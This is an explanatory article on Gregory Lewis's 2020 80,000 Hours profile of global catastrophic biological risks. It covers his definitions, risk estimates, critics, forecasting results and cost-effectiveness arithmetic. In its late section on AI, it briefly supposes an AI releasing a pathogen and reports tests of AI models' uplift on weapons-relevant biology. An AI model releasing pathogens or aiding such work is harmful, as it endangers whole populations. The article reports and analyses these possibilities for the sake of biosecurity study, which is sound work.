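# Gregory Lewis's 80,000 Hours profile on reducing global catastrophic biological risks

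## What is the profile, and what does it count as a global catastrophic biological risk?

*Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* is a report on biosecurity, the work of protecting people from biological threats, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who had moved into research at Oxford, wrote it for the careers charity 80,000 Hours in early 2020. Lewis argues that some biological disasters, far larger than COVID-19, could endanger humanity's future, and that more people should spend their careers on preventing them. The term for such risks, global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs), dates from about 2017.

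Lewis took a medical degree and a master's in public health at Cambridge, then worked as a junior doctor and a clinical fellow in public health. When Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in *Dr Greg Lewis on COVID-19 and reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, he was acting head of the Biosecurity Research Group at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University centre that studied large-scale threats to humanity. He was also working towards a doctorate in mathematical biology. He described his attempts to apply mathematical biology to the risks of biotechnology as still "in the larval stage" on the University of Oxford's page *Gregory Lewis*.

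Lewis counted only three people in the group, with backgrounds in international relations, mathematics and medicine, but the Future of Humanity Institute's *Biosecurity Research Group* page mentions that it advised the US National Academy of Sciences and helped run the safety system of iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. Lewis also disclosed that he was partly supported by a grant from Open Philanthropy, which he described as the main funder of work aimed expressly at GCBRs. His position gave him both knowledge of the field and a stake in its growth, and he acknowledged that sceptics discount alarm from people who make careers out of a risk.

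### How 80,000 Hours rates a problem

80,000 Hours is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. It is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out what helps others most and then do it. A problem profile is its standard article on one of the world's problems, which readers use to decide what to work on.

80,000 Hours rates each problem on scale, solvability and neglectedness. Scale is the good done per percentage point of the problem solved, and solvability is the number of percentage points solved for each 1% increase in resources. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one more person or dollar brings, which is larger when less effort already goes into the problem. Multiplying the three gives the good that one more person or dollar does. A huge problem can therefore be a poor choice of career if thousands of people already work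 on it.

80,000 Hours assessed GCBRs on scale, neglectedness and solvability, and placed them "among the most pressing problems to work on". It thought work on them could have a very large positive impact. It called the problem only "somewhat neglected" because billions of dollars a year already went to biosecurity, though it discounted this to about $1 billion to allow for imperfect targeting. It rated solvability as moderate because there were many ways to reduce the risk a little but no single fix.

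The neglectedness rating is the least certain of the three. 80,000 Hours explained in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* that it now counted only resources that people allocate with the intention of solving the problem. Very little biosecurity money goes to disasters of the size Lewis has in mind, so applying that rule strictly would probably give a figure well below $1 billion and make the problem look more neglected. 80,000 Hours itself called its figure a "guesstimate".

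### Publication and later versions

The report replaced an 80,000 Hours profile on biosecurity from 2016. It came out in March 2020, but sources disagree about the day. A post under Lewis's name on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, is dated 1 March. The forum's encyclopaedia entry, *Global catastrophic biological risk*, gives 9 March, and a podcast directory dates a narration of Lewis's text to 15 March. The report mentions the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March, so 80,000 Hours either published it after that or edited it after publication. 80,000 Hours presented the report to its readers as new in *The coronavirus crisis and our new review* (2020), which appeared on about 20 March, when COVID-19 had killed just over 11,000 people.

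An audio version of Lewis's text, narrated by the podcast's producer, Keiran Harris, followed on 15 April. The interview came out two days later, and about two-thirds of it covered COVID-19.

80,000 Hours also gives April 2020 as the first publication date of a shorter profile by its own staff, now called *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*. The staff reused much of Lewis's material in it and have kept it current. 80,000 Hours lists an update in January 2025, and the page now includes spending figures for 2026, so it is the better source for the organisation's present view. Lewis's text remains online as the "full report" behind it, but mostly dates from 2020. After FHI closed in April 2024, 80,000 Hours removed it from the report's list of centres that work expressly on GCBRs, which leaves three, but the author's note still lists Lewis as working there.

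### The definition and the 10% mark

Lewis builds his definition on the broader idea of a global catastrophic risk, which threatens both great damage to human welfare worldwide and humanity's long-term course. A global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR) is any such risk that is broadly biological, most obviously a major pandemic. The most extreme are existential risks, which threaten human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

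The long-term condition matters most because Lewis writes as a longtermist. He holds that how humanity's future goes is profoundly important, and that improving it should be a key aim of decisions now. To someone who counts only the people alive today, a pandemic that kills 15% of them is three times as bad as one that kills 5%. A longtermist may think it is much more than three times as bad if it could set civilisation on a worse long-term course and the smaller pandemic could not.

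In a note, Lewis quotes a working definition that Monica Schoch-Spana and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed in 2017. It covers events in which biological agents could cause a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector could not contain even by acting together. Left unchecked, the disaster would cause great suffering and sustained damage to governments, economies or global security. The definition includes natural outbreaks, deliberate releases and laboratory escapes.

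Lewis thinks the various definitions are broadly similar. They agree on the worst cases but differ on less severe ones. An outbreak that overwhelmed every government and crippled economies for a decade would meet the Johns Hopkins definition, but not Lewis's if humanity's long-run prospects remained intact.

Lewis concedes that it is much harder to judge whether an event threatens humanity's long-term course than whether it does severe damage worldwide. As a rough indicator, he uses the death of 10% of the world's people, or about 780 million in 2020, which he puts at the upper limit of all the disasters in recorded history. Reaching that threshold does not by itself make an event a GCBR. On Lewis's own figures, the Black Death killed about 10% of humanity, yet he told Lempel and colleagues that no pandemic in history had really reached the level of a GCBR.

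COVID-19 falls well short of Lewis's 10% mark. He called it a global catastrophe "by any commonsense definition", but did not think it threatened civilisation. Later figures support this. 80,000 Hours puts recorded deaths at around seven million, with many estimates far higher; the 10% mark is more than a hundred times the recorded toll. Lewis also excluded HIV/AIDS. He added that such disasters deserve great resources, and that a pandemic below his mark could still be among the worst events in human history.

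His more contentious exclusion is antimicrobial resistance, in which microbes stop responding to the drugs used to kill them. Lewis cites modelling by the accountancy firm KPMG and the research institute RAND Europe, in which the worst case was 100 million deaths over 35 years and a loss of 2% to 3.5% of world economic output. Those deaths would equal a little over 1% of the 2020 world population. Lewis also thinks the modellers were too pessimistic. RAND Europe's scenario had every pathogen becoming resistant to every antibiotic within 15 years, although many organisms have stayed susceptible for decades. Resistance also usually makes a microbe less fit, and neither model included any response, such as more research into new drugs as resistance rose.

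Lewis also argues, more simply, that humanity spent most of its past without antibiotics, so even the worst case is a return to conditions that people have already survived. This is a good reason to think that resistance alone would not end civilisation, but a weaker one for dismissing what resistance might do in combination with something else. Saskia Popescu takes a different view from Lewis on this point in *The existential threat of antimicrobial resistance*. Many people who die of influenza die of a bacterial infection that follows it, so an influenza pandemic could kill far more people if antibiotics no longer worked.

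Lewis suggests that the disagreement is partly verbal, since Popescu may not use "existential threat" to mean what longtermists mean by existential risk. But he suspects that she would still object to his ruling resistance out, and he is confident that others would. Her mechanism shows how a problem below the threshold could help push another over it, but not that resistance is a GCBR on its own. So even a longtermist who accepts Lewis's classification has some reason to care about resistance.

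### Would civilisation recover?

Whether 10% is the right threshold depends on what happens after a catastrophe. Lewis presumes that a biological event that caused civilisation to collapse would do great harm to humanity's future, even if many people survived. He calls this "commonsensical, but not inarguable", and sets out the case against it.

If a disaster killed 99% of humankind, about 78 million people would remain. By the usual estimates, that is many more than were alive at any one time in prehistory, and those much smaller populations lasted some 200,000 years. The survivors would also have knowledge and technology that prehistoric people lacked. They would have plenty of time to recover, since the earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years and new disasters seem unlikely to keep setting them back for that whole period. On this reasoning, humanity would still have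 good prospects after losing 99% of its people.

Lewis gives four reasons for doubt:

- History may be fragile and full of accidents. The one course of events that people have observed gives only limited reassurance that survivors would build an advanced civilisation again.
- Catastrophes may interact. One could set off others, and together they could amount to an existential risk.
- The present civilisation may be an unusually favourable one. Lewis asks readers to imagine a world under a totalitarian superpower, or one of constant war between great powers. A society that rebuilt itself quickly could still be worse at handling the next danger. He adds that the chance of managing the development of AI well seems to fall after a large biological catastrophe, even without a collapse.
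- Different catastrophes may share causes. The spread of weapons of mass destruction, for instance, bodes ill for biological risk and for humanity's handling of other new technologies, so a high risk of biological disaster may be a sign of wider trouble.

The last of these is a reason to worry about the conditions that produce biological risk, rather than about whether survivors could recover. The doubt about fragile history applies mainly to near-total losses. After a disaster at the 10% threshold, some seven billion people would be alive, with most of their institutions and industry, and nobody would need to rediscover farming or steel. If the danger to civilisation does begin at 10%, it must be because a shock of that size could start further disasters or leave the world with worse politics. That is possible, but Lewis offers little evidence for it, and he accepts that no past pandemic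 did lasting harm to global civilisation on anything close to the scale he has in mind. The threshold looks more like a cautious guess than a finding. Lewis calls his judgements here "highly controversial" and expects some readers to prefer a higher threshold, a lower one or a different indicator.

How often a collapse would be permanent has a large effect on priorities. Suppose, for illustration, that a collapse short of extinction is ten times as likely as extinction. If one collapse in a hundred is permanent, collapses add only a tenth as much to the long-run danger as extinction does, and a longtermist should concentrate on the pathogens that could kill everyone. If half are permanent, collapses add five times as much, and the same person should put most of the effort into preventing and containing the lesser catastrophes. Lewis thinks a lower threshold would also move priorities back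 towards those of conventional biosecurity.

Lewis judges that most of the risk from GCBRs is non-existential. So the more confident people are that humanity would recover from a catastrophe, the less reason they have to choose biosecurity over a field where the danger is mainly existential, such as AI, his main example. He thinks GCBRs should be a "more junior member" of a longtermist's portfolio than AI, though not by a wide margin, and that people whose skills suit biology should look at biosecurity first.

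In its shorter profile, 80,000 Hours now acknowledges "reasonable debate" about whether an engineered pandemic could cause extinction, and notes that past societies recovered from plagues that killed as much as half their people. It still thinks a future pandemic could be worse than those plagues, affect the whole world, and do so much damage that civilisation never recovers. It also argues that preventing such pandemics is worthwhile on a range of worldviews, because they would do terrible harm to people alive today. A reader who accepts that argument can support much of the same work without deciding whether civilisation would recover.

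## How likely did Lewis think such a catastrophe was, and does the evidence bear him out?

Lewis put the chance that human action would cause a GCBR this century at around 1% or more, and thought the natural risk was lower. He drew on four kinds of evidence, all of which he called "equivocal": expert opinion, past plagues, trends in biotechnology and numerical models. None of them yields the 1% directly, and much of the numerical work concerns extinction, a far rarer outcome than the death of a tenth of humanity.

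### Expert opinion and past plagues

Several expert bodies have warned that the world is badly prepared for very large outbreaks, but Lewis knew of only one survey that asked how likely the worst ones were. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford estimated the chance of various disasters before 2100. Their median answers were:

| | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
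|---|---|---|---|
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

COVID-19 has since killed well over a million people, so the event that participants gave a 60% chance has already happened, if the virus had a natural origin. Their other estimates are hard to test. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, warned that the answers were probably subjective and unreliable, because the organisers did not correct for who chose to respond or calibrate the respondents beforehand. Lewis gives the survey little weight. His impression is that many experts are sceptical of disasters on this scale, partly because bioterrorism kills almost nobody in a typical year. His own estimate is also lower than the participants'. They gave a 5% chance to a natural pandemic killing a billion people, and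 he gives less than 1%. A billion deaths would have been about 15% of humanity in 2008, which is above his 10% threshold.

Lewis thinks four historical disasters came close to being a GCBR. On the cautious estimates he prefers, the Plague of Justinian killed about 3% of the world's people in the sixth century, the Black Death about 10% in the fourteenth, and the influenza of 1918 between 2.5% and 5%. The fourth disaster was the series of epidemics that followed European colonists into the Americas. Mexico lost about 80% of its native population in the sixteenth century, largely to disease, and some other peoples may have lost as much as 98%.

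These numbers are uncertain. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the death toll of the Plague of Justinian at 25 million, while Lewis puts it at six million. Lewis also cites Mordechai and colleagues (2019), who found little sign of a great disaster in the papyri, inscriptions and pollen of the period. Even if the numbers are right, each case falls short of a global catastrophe. The older plagues left whole continents untouched, and the 1918 influenza reached almost everywhere but killed a smaller share of people and changed history less. Lewis treats these cases as a partial "proof of principle". They show that disease can kill most of a population and can help to bring down a civilisation, and he knows of no law of nature that would stop one outbreak from doing both worldwide. The cases are therefore evidence that such a catastrophe is possible, but they give little help in estimating its probability.

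Modern air travel, dense cities and large numbers of livestock help new diseases to emerge and spread, while sanitation, vaccines and drugs limit the damage. Lewis cites modelling by the firm AIR Worldwide, which estimated that a return of the 1918 influenza would again kill tens of millions, but a much smaller share of the population, because the risk of death in each case would be 90% lower. He concludes, with little confidence, that the danger from natural pandemics has declined. 80,000 Hours now guesses that they are becoming more frequent but much less damaging.

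### What biotechnology changes

Lewis worries about human action mainly because of biotechnology. Scientists have already recreated polio, the 1918 influenza virus and horsepox, a relative of smallpox, so the plagues of the past could in principle return. Deliberately designed microbes might also be more harmful than natural ones, because natural selection favours microbes that reproduce well rather than those that do the most harm, and because existing life covers only a tiny part of what biology could produce.

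Later evidence supports the last point. In January 2026, Richard Moulange, a specialist in AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that researchers had used an AI model to design new viruses that infect bacteria. Some of them outperformed the best natural ones. These viruses do not infect people, but the result shows that design can beat evolution at a chosen task.

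Lewis qualifies his argument in his notes. The altered influenza strains that caused an outcry in 2011 and 2012 spread rather poorly between mammals and caused milder disease than the strain they came from. Carrying out an attack also takes practical skills that many state and non-state weapons programmes never mastered. Lewis thinks advances in biotechnology probably help less with these skills than with the underlying science.

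### Three attempts to calculate the risk of extinction

Lewis reproduces three calculations by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, all of which estimate extinction risk over a century.

For laboratory research, they begin with a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in US research on potential pandemic pathogens would start a global pandemic. They double this to include deliberate misuse, then multiply by four, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. This gives a worldwide chance of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They also assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction or a comparable permanent collapse, so the chance of that outcome is 0.00016% to 0.008% over 100 years.

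Lewis's profile gives that range correctly but misstates the accident rate used to calculate it. The rate it gives, 0.01% to 0.2% a year, would produce a range of 0.0008% to 0.016%. This error matters less than the assumed 1 in 10,000, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves call "somewhat arbitrary". If the true figure were 1 in 100, the result would be a hundred times higher.

For bioterrorism and biological warfare, they assume that deaths follow a power law. Under this rule, the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people equals *x* raised to a fixed negative power. Earlier research had put the power at about −0.5 for terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, so each tenfold rise in deaths makes an attack about three times rarer. The chance that any one attack kills at least five billion people is then:

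(5,000,000,000)^−0.5 ≈ 0.000014

If there is one attack a year and a 10% chance that five billion deaths would lead to extinction, the risk is about 0.014% a century. For war the exponent is −0.41, so about one war in 10,000 would kill five billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume a war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons cause the deaths and a 10% chance that extinction follows, which gives a risk of about 0.005% a century.

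Once someone has chosen the power, the answer for five billion deaths follows by arithmetic, and no facts about real pathogens, vaccines or terrorists can change it. The deadliest bioterrorist attack in the data that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite killed five people, a billion times fewer than would die in the event they want to predict. Over so wide a range, small changes in the power have large effects: using −0.6 instead of −0.5 makes the answer about nine times smaller, and using −0.4 makes it about nine times larger. A power this close to zero also guarantees that the rarest and largest attacks account for most of the expected deaths, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie present as perhaps their most interesting implication. The attacks of 11 September 2001 give this some support, since they account for most US deaths from terrorism, but the formula would have produced the same result without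 that evidence.

The bioterrorism estimate also looks too high in one respect, because the formula assumes that every attack kills at least one person. Only one of the 42 bioterrorist incidents that Gryphon counted between 1972 and 2014 killed anyone. If the power law applies only to deadly attacks, the risk falls to about 0.0003% a century. Lewis has reasons to think the models' estimates are too low. The models use conservative assumptions, leave out some routes to disaster and don't account for technological trends that he thinks increase the danger. The three models' estimates add up to less than 0.03% a century, about a seventieth of the survey's 2% for an engineered pandemic. These were Lewis's two sources of numbers for extinction, and neither is strong.

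### Where the 1% comes from

Lewis's own 1% estimate covers all human-caused GCBRs, including those that most people would survive. His reasons for it are the troubling developments in biotechnology and the lack of a long safety record for risks of this kind. These are grounds for concern, but they don't show that 1% is a better estimate than 0.3% or 3%.

He mostly keeps this figure separate from the risk of extinction. In a note on cost-effectiveness, however, he uses 1% a century for existential risk and calls his assumptions "reasonable to conservative". Since he thinks most of the risk from GCBRs is non-existential, that implies a total above 2% a century. The phrase "or greater" in his main estimate allows for this, but a reader could easily miss how much it covers.

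Lewis has firmer evidence on natural risk. Modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 10% a century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.9^2000, effectively zero. At 0.001% a century, it would have been about 98%. Lewis cites Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), who used this record to put an upper limit of 1 in 14,000 a year on natural extinction risk, or about 0.7% a century.

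But the 200,000-year record only limits the risk of extinction. Humanity could have lost a tenth of its people many times over and still be here. Lewis therefore adds that history contains arguably no true GCBR, and that modern changes are unlikely to have raised the natural risk by the "orders of magnitude" it would take to reach 1%. This assumes that the risk started far below 1%, which recorded history is too short to show. Even if the true rate were 14% a century, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no GCBR in 20 centuries. Counting the Black Death as a GCBR would give a rate of about 5% a century, the same as the survey's median for a billion deaths. To get below 1%, Lewis must either believe that modern medicine has cut the danger considerably or define GCBRs to exclude plagues from which civilisation recovered. He does both, so his view is consistent, but the 200,000-year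 record does not establish it.

His ranking of human above natural risk is more secure than either number. The survey's participants also ranked human risk higher for events causing a billion deaths and for extinction, but not for events causing a million deaths. In another paper, Millett and Snyder-Beattie also attributed the vast majority of GCBR to human agency, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Future of Humanity Institute Releases Three Papers on Biorisks*. But that paper came from Lewis's own institute, so it is not independent support.

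### Accident, malice and the spread of capability

Lewis leans towards seeing deliberate misuse as the greater human-caused risk. Very few of the things that can go wrong in biology would cause a global disaster, and someone who searches for one is more likely to find it than someone who makes a mistake. He leans this way even though accidents should be more common, since well-meaning scientists vastly outnumber people who want to cause a plague. One of his loose analogies is that road accidents kill far more people than vehicle attacks, but attacks make up a disproportionate share of the events with many victims.

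An EA Forum post, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, reaches a similar view and attributes only about 5% of the risk to well-intentioned accidents. The two categories can overlap, though, since over 80% of the risk the post assigns to state weapons programmes comes from accidental or unauthorised release. In such a case, a government would have made the pathogen on purpose but not chosen to release it, so preventing the disaster would require both arms control and laboratory safety.

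In Lewis's model of deliberate misuse, only the most capable actors, such as states, can exploit a new danger when it first becomes possible. Exploiting it then gets easier until almost any ill-disposed person could do it, and at some point society finds a defence that ends the danger. An individual can do less harm than a state, but there are many more individuals. Lewis therefore expects most of the risk to come at first from sophisticated actors and to shift over time towards less sophisticated ones.

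The model assumes that every danger eventually ends and that the number of dangers is limited. Lewis calls these assumptions "very dubious" but decisive. If some dangers never ended, disaster would be inevitable and people could only delay it. He thinks this is unlikely. He adds that it makes sense to plan for the worlds where effort can succeed. This is sound advice, but it does not make those worlds more probable.

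### The sceptics' case

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) disputes a much bolder estimate than Lewis's. Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* Lewis cites for the survival argument, gives a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe within about a century. Thorstad found little support for that number in the book's arguments. Earlier in the series, he had also criticised Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates as poorly supported, though they are far lower than Ord's.

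Much of Thorstad's case rests on the failures of past programmes. Ord describes the size of the Soviet bioweapons programme, which had thousands of scientists and huge stockpiles, but leaves out its failures. Thorstad quotes a bioweapons expert who concluded that the programme never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a war, or even a battle. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose members included trained chemists and biologists, tried to make an anthrax weapon and failed. A thousand-page report for the US government on risky pathogen research included no scenario with more than 80 million deaths, about a tenth of Lewis's threshold.

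The cult's failure counts against Lewis's 1% as well as Ord's figure, because it suggests that even a well-funded group with scientific training may not manage a mass-casualty attack. The Soviet record is less reassuring. A contagious disease that could spread back to an army's own side is a poor military weapon, though it could still cause a global catastrophe. Few states have wanted such a weapon, but *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* cites Soviet work on genetically engineered smallpox as evidence that the Soviet Union did.

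Extinction is also much harder to cause than catastrophe. A disease that killed everyone would have to get past quarantine everywhere, since one country that kept it out might be enough to save the species, and the biotechnology that made the disease possible would also have improved vaccines and detection. These are good reasons to doubt Ord's 1 in 30, but they bear much less on Lewis's estimate, which includes catastrophes that some people survive.

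Thorstad remarked that nobody believes 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would produce an existential catastrophe. Critics commenting on his post objected that the right comparison is 10,000 natural pandemics, some of which would be far deadlier. They also pointed out that amateur biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than it was in 2023, and that no evidence about it can exist yet. The most damaging complaint is that he overstates how much experts agree. Thorstad writes that most are "deeply skeptical" of Ord's claim, but he cites a few individual experts and studies rather than a poll of the field. He has shown that Ord's argument for his number is thin and that serious scholars doubt the extreme scenarios, but not that most experts do.

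### What forecasters and specialists predicted

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, is a better guide to opinion than the 2008 survey. Its 169 participants were 89 "superforecasters", who had excelled at short-range prediction, and 80 experts, 14 of whom specialised in biological risk. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, reports that eight of the 14 were graduate students and only seven completed the final survey.

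The tournament's organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, the same threshold Lewis uses. 80,000 Hours reports median estimates of roughly 1% to 3% across the two groups for a biological catastrophe by 2100. Lewis's estimate of 1% for human-caused GCBRs is consistent with those figures, although the tournament's definition does not include long-term harm.

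The specialists' median estimate for extinction was 1.01%, more than eighty times the superforecasters' 0.012%. 80,000 Hours gives the range as 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100, but the low end does not match Williams's figure, which is about 1 in 8,300. The groups differed mostly over how bad a catastrophe could get. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe is crude, but it suggests that the specialists thought perhaps one catastrophe in three would cause human extinction, and the superforecasters perhaps one in eighty.

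There are reasons to distrust both groups' estimates. The institute recruited some experts through organisations that work on existential risk, and Williams thinks they were probably more worried than typical biosecurity professionals. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years. The specialists' greater concern is also hard to explain, because the two groups gave fairly similar answers about laboratory escapes and the use of biological weapons. Williams suggests that the specialists may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen, or that one group's overall estimate was inconsistent with its answers about particular routes.

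The result still weakens Thorstad's claim about experts, since the specialists' estimate was about a third of Ord's. One reader complained that Thorstad's series mentioned that the superforecasters lowered their estimate of extinction risk during the tournament, from 0.1% to 0.01%, but not that the specialists raised theirs from 0.7% to 1%. Seven specialists are too few to establish what the field believes, but they are the only ones in the comparison.

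### Has AI lowered the barriers?

Under Lewis's model, dangerous abilities will spread from states to groups and then to individuals, and AI could speed this up. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the early research, concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk and that many of the studies were speculative or had weak methods. The evidence has changed a good deal since then, though more about skilled people than about beginners.

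The need for practical laboratory knowledge was long the main reason for reassurance. In 2025 the biosecurity group SecureBio tested virologists and AI models on this knowledge with questions about why virology experiments had gone wrong. Moulange told Wiblin that expert virologists scored 22% on questions in their own specialities, while the best AI model scored about 45%. He also described trials by Anthropic in which each new generation of its models gave biologists with doctorates more help on tasks relevant to weapons. By late 2025, the biologists' results came close to a danger threshold that the company had set in advance.

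Beginners gained much less. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, from early 2026, describes a trial in which the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices harmless laboratory tasks. Some had a mid-2025 language model and others had only the internet. Between 5% and 7% of each group completed the three core tasks, with no significant difference between the groups. According to *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*, the novices with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and some critics think the trial was too small to detect a real benefit. The models are also well out of date now. In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices to cause severe biological harm.

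So the actors in the middle of Lewis's range seem to have become more dangerous first. Moulange thinks AI gives the biggest boost to trained individuals and moderately capable groups, who know enough to use its advice but could not manage without it. He also thinks it could help state programmes build worse weapons. The first effect fits Lewis's prediction that the danger would spread to less sophisticated actors, but the second means the most sophisticated may become more dangerous at the same time. Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1% to 2%, though such a pandemic could fall far short of a GCBR.

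Much of the research focuses on people acting alone. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* examines individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus, and warns that this is only one narrow route to misuse. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson's complaint that attention to lone attackers leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". This gap is serious if Lewis is right that sophisticated actors pose most of the risk at first.

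How much the lower barriers matter depends on why attacks have been so rare. According to Transformer, the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year. Yet the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history killed five people. This suggests that very few people with the skill to carry out an attack want to, in which case AI adds less danger than Lewis's model implies. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues instead that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe, and that technical limits have mostly held them back.

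## What did the profile tell people to do, and what became of the advice?

Even if the risk is as high as Lewis thought, one more person working on it may make little difference. The US government alone planned to spend about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, while spending on AI safety was only tens of millions of dollars. Lewis therefore had to explain why newcomers could still do much good.

### Why billions might not be enough

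Lewis had general reasons to expect the problem to be neglected. People reason badly about rare and unpredictable disasters, and politicians answer to voters who are alive now. Most of those who would benefit from preventing a GCBR live in other countries or have not been born, so neither markets nor governments have much reason to pay for it. Interest in health security also surges after an outbreak, then fades. Lewis admitted to Lempel and colleagues that this reasoning does not show how neglected the problem is.

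His $3 billion figure combined the biosecurity and pandemic preparedness parts of a $14 billion federal "health security" budget, at about $1.6 billion each. His guess of $1 billion a year worldwide takes into account that some money is aimed at smaller threats, such as the billion-dollar efforts to develop and stockpile vaccines for anthrax, which hardly ever spreads from person to person. In a later note, 80,000 Hours explains that most of the $1 billion represents work that doesn't explicitly target GCBRs but is unusually useful against them.

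80,000 Hours now puts US biodefence spending at $17 billion in 2019 and $27 billion in 2026. Lewis's figure for 2019 was $3 billion, and the difference almost certainly reflects a wider definition. For current figures, 80,000 Hours refers readers to a budget breakdown by the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank. *Introducing CSR's new Biodefense Budget Breakdown* (Regan 2023) describes the breakdown as covering all biodefence investment in the federal budget, whereas Lewis counted two budget lines. On the wider definition, spending rose by about 60% in seven years, before adjusting for inflation. Neither total shows how much goes towards disasters of the size Lewis has in mind.

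Large budgets can also fall short of what officials think is needed. ASPR (2026), the US agency for health emergencies, estimated that medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs would need $66.9 billion over five years, and expected a shortfall of $33.5 billion if funding stayed at the level proposed for 2026. But officials made that estimate without regard to competing priorities, and much of the money would maintain defences against familiar threats. The shortfall is therefore better evidence that biodefence as a whole is underfunded than that work on GCBRs is.

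Lewis also cited a World Bank estimate that spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion on joint work on human and animal health would make pandemics 20% less likely and earn a return of 14% to 49%. He thought this was optimistic. He roughly calculated that a 10% reduction would only just cover the costs, and guessed that the truth lay between the two estimates.

Lewis's two examples of a fixable gap were the governance of dual-use research and the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons. In 2020 the convention had 183 parties, about three full-time staff and a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's restaurant. Many states did not pay what they owed. The 2017 meeting went ahead only because other states had overpaid, and the 2018 meeting ended a day early for lack of funds. Lewis told Lempel and colleagues that nobody could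 simply send the staff a cheque, but he thought more capacity would help strengthen the norm against these weapons.

Lewis also describes the treaty's main weaknesses, which more staff would not fix. It has no way to verify or enforce compliance, and a single state can block a decision. Fewer than half of its parties had reported on their laboratories and defence programmes in the previous three years, and 57 had never done so. The Soviet Union ran a secret programme with tens of thousands of employees after signing. A larger staff could chase missing reports and keep meetings running, which would be cheap and useful, but it is much less clear whether it would stop a government determined to cheat.

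### What would it cost to save a year of healthy life?

Lewis cites a calculation by Millett and Snyder-Beattie to show that the work could be good value. They imagined a $250 billion programme that cut the risk of human extinction from biological threats by 1% of its current level, for example from 2% to 1.98%. They estimated that this would cost between $0.13 and $1,600 per year of healthy life. Lewis considers this better value than extra health spending in rich countries.

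The calculation has the form:

cost per year of life = programme cost ÷ (extinction risk × 1% × years of life at stake)

The two ends of the range differ by a factor of about 12,000. So do two of the risk estimates in the 2017 paper: the 2% from the 2008 conference survey and the lowest estimate for accidents and misuse in pathogen research. With a 2% risk, a cost of $0.13 implies that about 10^16 years of life are at stake, equivalent to ten billion people living for a million years. Applying the same number to the paper's other estimates gives these costs:

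| Source of the risk estimate | Extinction risk per century | Cost per year of healthy life |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey, engineered pandemic | 2% | $0.13 |
| Power law for bioterrorism | 0.014% | $18 |
| Pathogen research, high estimate | 0.008% | $31 |
| Power law for biological warfare | 0.005% | $50 |
| Pathogen research, low estimate | 0.00016% | $1,600 |

The 13-cent figure therefore depends on a survey that Lewis tells readers to "weigh lightly". Without the survey, the range starts at about $18. Lewis also writes that the programme would reduce the risk by between 0.02 and about 2 in a million over a century. That fits the models but not the 13-cent figure, because a 1% cut in the survey's 2% risk is 200 in a million. If the bioterrorism formula covers only attacks that kill someone, its estimate rises from about $18 to about $750.

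All these figures count the loss of everyone who might have lived in the future. They assume a "total view" of population ethics, on which adding good lives makes the world better, and they do not discount future benefits. Lewis calls both assumptions controversial. With discounting, the programme is far less cost-effective under the models' low risk estimates, though under the survey's higher estimates it would still be competitive with health care in rich countries.

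His alternative counts only lives cut short, not people who would never be born. On this basis, he estimates a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per year of healthy life, which he still considers competitive. He assumes an existential risk of 1% a century and a cost of $1 billion a year to remove a hundredth of that risk. Over a century, $100 billion would then avert a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everyone. With 7.8 billion people alive, that would save 780,000 lives on average. If each person had 40 years left, each year of life saved would cost about $3,200.

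This version requires no unusual views about future people, but it depends on the 1% risk estimate. At the three models' combined risk of less than 0.03%, Lewis's range would rise to at least $50,000 to $870,000, and much of it would no longer look like a bargain. Both calculations also assume a price for reducing the risk without identifying a programme that could do it, so they show what the reduction would be worth if someone could achieve it at that price.

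### Redirecting existing work

Lewis saw three ways to add to the existing effort. People could join conventional biosecurity without trying to change it, which he compared to buying an index fund. They could steer that effort towards GCBRs, by adapting existing projects or persuading colleagues to give the worst cases more weight. Or they could start separate projects that overlapped little with existing work.

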